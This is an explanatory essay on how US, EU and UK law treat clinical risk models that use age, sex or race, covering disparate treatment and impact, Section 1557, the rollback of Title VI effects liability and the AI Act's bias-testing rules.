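Suppose a hospital predicts heart disease with a model that includes age, sex and race, and uses the predictions to allocate the limited places in a prevention program. A patient who misses out because the race term lowered his score could complain of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. If the hospital instead dropped race and ranked patients by predicted spending, like the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a Black patient could complain of disparate impact, which means that a neutral practice burdens one group more than others. Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues (2025), in *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, explain that an organization can be liable for such an effect even without evidence of intent.

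The U.S. Supreme Court first recognized disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company whose diploma and test requirements kept Black workers out of better jobs without predicting who would do those jobs well. A gap between groups does not by itself make a practice unlawful, because the organization can show that the practice meets a real need. The complainant can then reply that an alternative would meet that need with less harm. The spending algorithm, for example, could have predicted illness instead of cost. A well-calibrated model that catches a smaller share of cases in one group because the disease is rarer there would be much easier to defend.

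Treating patients differently by race needs a far stronger justification. In its 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, the Supreme Court required that any use of race be necessary to achieve a compelling interest. The same standard applies to hospitals that receive federal money.

### The American rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in federally funded health programs, which include nearly every hospital. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a provision on clinical tools, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (45 CFR 92.210). It bars hospitals from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools. Hospitals must make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these attributes,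 and reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The definition covers "any automated or non-automated tool" that supports clinical decisions, so it includes paper point scores as well as neural networks. According to Fierce Healthcare, HHS meant it to include tools for risk prediction, diagnosis and resource allocation. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* says many other tools used in health care fall outside the definition.

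The rule doesn't ban any input. In its commentary on the rule, HHS called race highly suspect as an input and said that age is more likely to have a sound clinical purpose. The hospital in the example could therefore keep age, sex and race if it could justify them, though race would need the best evidence.

The duty to identify tools is poorly matched to the risk of discrimination. It covers almost every risk model, because almost all of them use age, but not a neural network that reads only chest X-rays, even though such networks can encode a patient's race. The ban on discrimination still applies to that network, but the hospital has no specific duty to check whether it discriminates.

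Hospitals had 300 days from July 5, 2024 to comply with the two duties, so the deadline was May 1, 2025. HHS does not appear to have announced any case against a hospital over a clinical risk model since then. In its 2024 commentary, HHS said it would consider a hospital's size, what the developer had disclosed and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating its tools. A hospital that keeps a list of its tools, asks developers for accuracy by group and records its decisions would probably meet that standard.

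The regulations under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 set a separate test for age. A program may use age as a stand-in for another characteristic if it needs to measure that characteristic, age is a reasonable guide to it, and measuring it directly in each person is impractical. Heart disease models fit this test well, because age stands in for past artery damage that most records don't show. The last condition could become harder to meet if coronary calcium scans become cheap and routine.

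### What *Tennessee v. Kennedy* left standing

The 2024 rule defined sex discrimination to include discrimination based on gender identity. On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi voided that part of the rule in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce the voided provisions but would continue to enforce the protections for race, color, national origin, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex. The provision on clinical tools therefore remains in effect.

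The ruling matters most for transgender patients. A model with separate equations for men and women may give a poor estimate for a woman who was recorded male at birth and takes estrogen. If the hospital refuses to consider which equation suits her, she can no longer file a gender-identity discrimination complaint with HHS under this rule. The ruling does not affect complaints that the model is less accurate for women than for men.

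### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. For about 60 years, federal agencies' Title VI regulations also covered discriminatory effects (disparate impact). In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations that December. HHS followed with a rule issued and effective on July 23, 2026.

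LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, lists the provisions HHS deleted. The most important one banned criteria or methods that have the effect of discriminating by race. HHS also removed a requirement that organizations act to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination, and a clause that let them give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately.

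In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact. That left federal agencies as the only enforcers of the effects rule, and a patient with a disparate-impact complaint now has practically no remedy under Title VI.

What remains under Section 1557 is less clear. The Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on whether it allows disparate-impact claims, but the case ended without a decision (CHLPI, 2025). The Section 1557 regulations take their specific prohibitions on race discrimination from the Title VI regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024), so deleting the effects test from those regulations probably removed it from Section 1557 too. The prohibitions on age discrimination come from separate regulations, which still cover actions that have the effect of excluding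 people by age. A hospital could therefore face a federal complaint about a model's effects on older patients where a complaint about its effects on Black patients would fail.

### The case for the change and the case against it

HHS argues that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, so a regulation about effects goes further than Congress did. It also argues that hospitals and universities may respond to the threat of an investigation by balancing their numbers by race. Paula Stannard, who directs the department's civil rights office, said that HHS would not press doctors and hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The department added that the old rule raised constitutional concerns, caused confusion and made compliance more expensive.

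Opponents reply that most unequal treatment today comes from policies that look neutral. In the National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections*, the attorney Dylan Nicole de Kervor argues that the effects rules let communities challenge barriers that appear neutral but cause harm. Representative Bobby Scott makes a similar point in the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Scott Statement on ED and HHS Eliminating Disparate Impact Provisions*. Opponents also object that the government changed long-standing rules without asking for public comment beforehand.

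Clinical risk models give some support to both sides. A hospital that feared an investigation might set separate thresholds to equalize lung screening rates, a policy that Coots and colleagues found can harm members of the groups it is meant to protect. But the effects rule never required equal rates, because a hospital could defend a practice that served a medical need. Clearer guidance on that defense would have dealt with much of the worry. Without the effects rule, patients have less protection from tools like the spending algorithm. A ban on intentional discrimination would hardly cover that algorithm, because nobody intended it to disadvantage Black patients and it didn't use race.

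### Open use of race, and harm through proxies

A model that openly uses race can still be challenged legally. HHS (2026) found in September that Duke's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. That case did not involve a clinical tool, but it shows that the department is acting against the open use of race in medicine.

The prevention program is more likely to be challenged than the advice on statins. If two patients have the same readings and the race term gives one of them the last place, the other has a clear complaint of disparate treatment. Advising one patient on statins doesn't take a place from another, so a patient would have to show that the race term made the advice worse. But the hospital would struggle to show that it needs race to advise on statins, since race rarely changes the advice and PREVENT offers a race-free alternative. The makers of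 the breast cancer model would have a better argument, because leaving race out made it badly underestimate Black women's risk.

The closest American cases concern Covid-19 drugs. When supplies were short in the winter of 2021–22, New York told doctors to count being non-white or Hispanic as a risk factor when deciding who got antiviral pills. Several people sued, but courts dismissed the cases because the plaintiffs could not show that the guidance had harmed them. The courts never ruled on whether a state may use race this way.

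HHS's deletions include the Title VI provisions that most directly supported remedies that select people by race, such as the transplant network's policy of restoring waiting time to Black kidney candidates. The Section 1557 rule still lets hospitals take "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome past barriers, but it is unclear whether a step that selects people by race qualifies. The waiting-time policy is easier to defend than a general racial preference because it corrects a documented harm to identified patients.

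Harm through proxies has become much harder to challenge under federal law. A patient would have to show that the hospital chose the model at least partly because of its effect on a racial group. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing about a harmful effect and going ahead anyway is not enough. HHS will still consider statistical gaps along with other evidence of intent, and the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) advises organizations to keep monitoring them. But a hospital's lawyers might advise against auditing the model by race, for fear of producing evidence against the hospital. Without such audits, the hospital could miss the harm altogether.

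### Disclosure rules for health software

Hospitals rely on disclosure to know which inputs a model uses. Since January 2025, federally certified electronic record systems have had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including whether it uses race, ethnicity, sex or date of birth. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes this as part of the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

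The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs HHS's certification program, ended that requirement in October 2026 with a rule that takes effect on December 28. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the duties to display these facts and to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule does not keep a separate duty to disclose demographic inputs.

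According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the main readers are the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not doctors at the bedside. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) had warned ONC in February that algorithms can copy and amplify human bias.

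The critics have the better argument on this point. ONC relies partly on the nondiscrimination rule, but that rule requires hospitals to find out which tools use race, sex or age, and the disclosures were the easiest way to do so. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts, but this is easier for a large hospital system than for a small rural hospital.

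### State law

The Section 1557 rule does not override state laws that give more protection, and Mondaq notes that many state civil rights laws still cover disparate impact, so the consequences for the hospital depend on where it is. California bans discrimination in programs that receive state money, and its regulations cover practices with a discriminatory effect. A patient there could ask a court to stop the hospital from using a spending algorithm.

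Texas took the opposite approach in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. The law bans developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and says a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

### The European Union

In the European Union, the hospital would first need a legal basis for holding data on race. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats age and sex as ordinary personal data, but Article 9 prohibits the use of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, or that concern health, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, research, and medical care by professionals who have a duty of confidentiality. The hospital already relies on an exception for its blood pressure readings, but for race it would also have to show that it needs the information for the patient's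 care. As with the American test, this is easier to show for the breast cancer model than for the statin decision. The question seldom arises, because many European health systems don't record patients' ethnicity.

A model that leaves out race may still fall under EU rules on sensitive data. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal sensitive information. The case concerned the names of officials' spouses, which can reveal sexual orientation. A hospital that used surnames to guess patients' ethnicity would probably need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

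EU law also bans direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. A 2000 directive bans racial discrimination in health care and lets individuals bring both kinds of claim, so a patient could challenge the spending algorithm and the hospital would have to justify it. Protection against sex discrimination in services is narrower, and no EU directive covers age discrimination in health care, so national law governs it. Accuracy isn't always a sufficient defense. Doctors routinely use sex to predict risk, but since 2012 insurers in the EU have not been allowed to charge men and women different premiums, however well sex predicts claims.

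Developers can't check a model for racial bias without data on race, so the EU's AI Act (2024) lets them use specially protected data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, a category that includes emergency triage and many AI medical devices. They may do this only if other data, including artificial data, would be inadequate. They must limit access to the sensitive data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

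In 2026 the EU amended the Act to extend the permission beyond developers of high-risk systems, to organizations that use AI and to other kinds of AI system. The use must still be strictly necessary. The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as triage, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, developers may use these data to look for bias, but the Act does not require them to.

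The permission covers checking and correcting a model, so it does not allow a hospital to use race to predict a patient's risk. It would probably not cover separate thresholds for each racial group either, because the hospital would have to look up every patient's race for as long as it used the model. The deletion rule also makes it hard to repeat a check years later, when the patients or the model may have changed.

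### The United Kingdom

Britain's Equality Act 2010 has different rules for age, sex and race. It lets a health service treat adults differently because of their age if this is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Screening people for a disease only at the ages when it is common would usually meet this test. Refusing intensive care to everyone over 80 probably would not, because doctors can assess each patient's chances directly. When the ban on age discrimination in services took effect in 2012, the government considered exempting health care but decided not to. The ban doesn't cover services for people under 18.

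Direct discrimination by sex has no such general defense, but the Act has specific exceptions. A hospital may offer a service to one sex if only that sex needs it, as with cervical screening, or if a joint service would be less effective and the restriction is proportionate. A claim of direct discrimination also requires a comparison between people whose circumstances are not materially different. A hospital could argue that a man and a woman with different risks of heart disease are in different circumstances, so advising them differently is not discrimination. The argument is somewhat circular when the model derives the difference in risk from sex, but nobody seems to have challenged the practice in court.

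Britain's Equality Act provides no general defense for direct discrimination by race, yet British doctors routinely use ethnicity in risk prediction. QRISK3, the heart risk score that England's guidelines recommend, uses it. One argument for this is that a more accurate estimate does not treat anyone less favorably. That holds for advice on statins but not for a program with too few places. Another is the Act's provision on positive action, which allows proportionate steps to meet a group's different needs or overcome a disadvantage. It could justify inviting South Asian patients to diabetes checks earlier, but not a race term that moves a disadvantaged group down a waiting list.

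British law permits organizations to use ethnicity data to monitor equality of treatment, and public bodies must consider how their decisions affect protected groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that a Welsh police force had breached this duty because it never took reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret, but the court held that this did not excuse the police. A public hospital that buys a risk model without checking how it performs for each group could face the same ruling.
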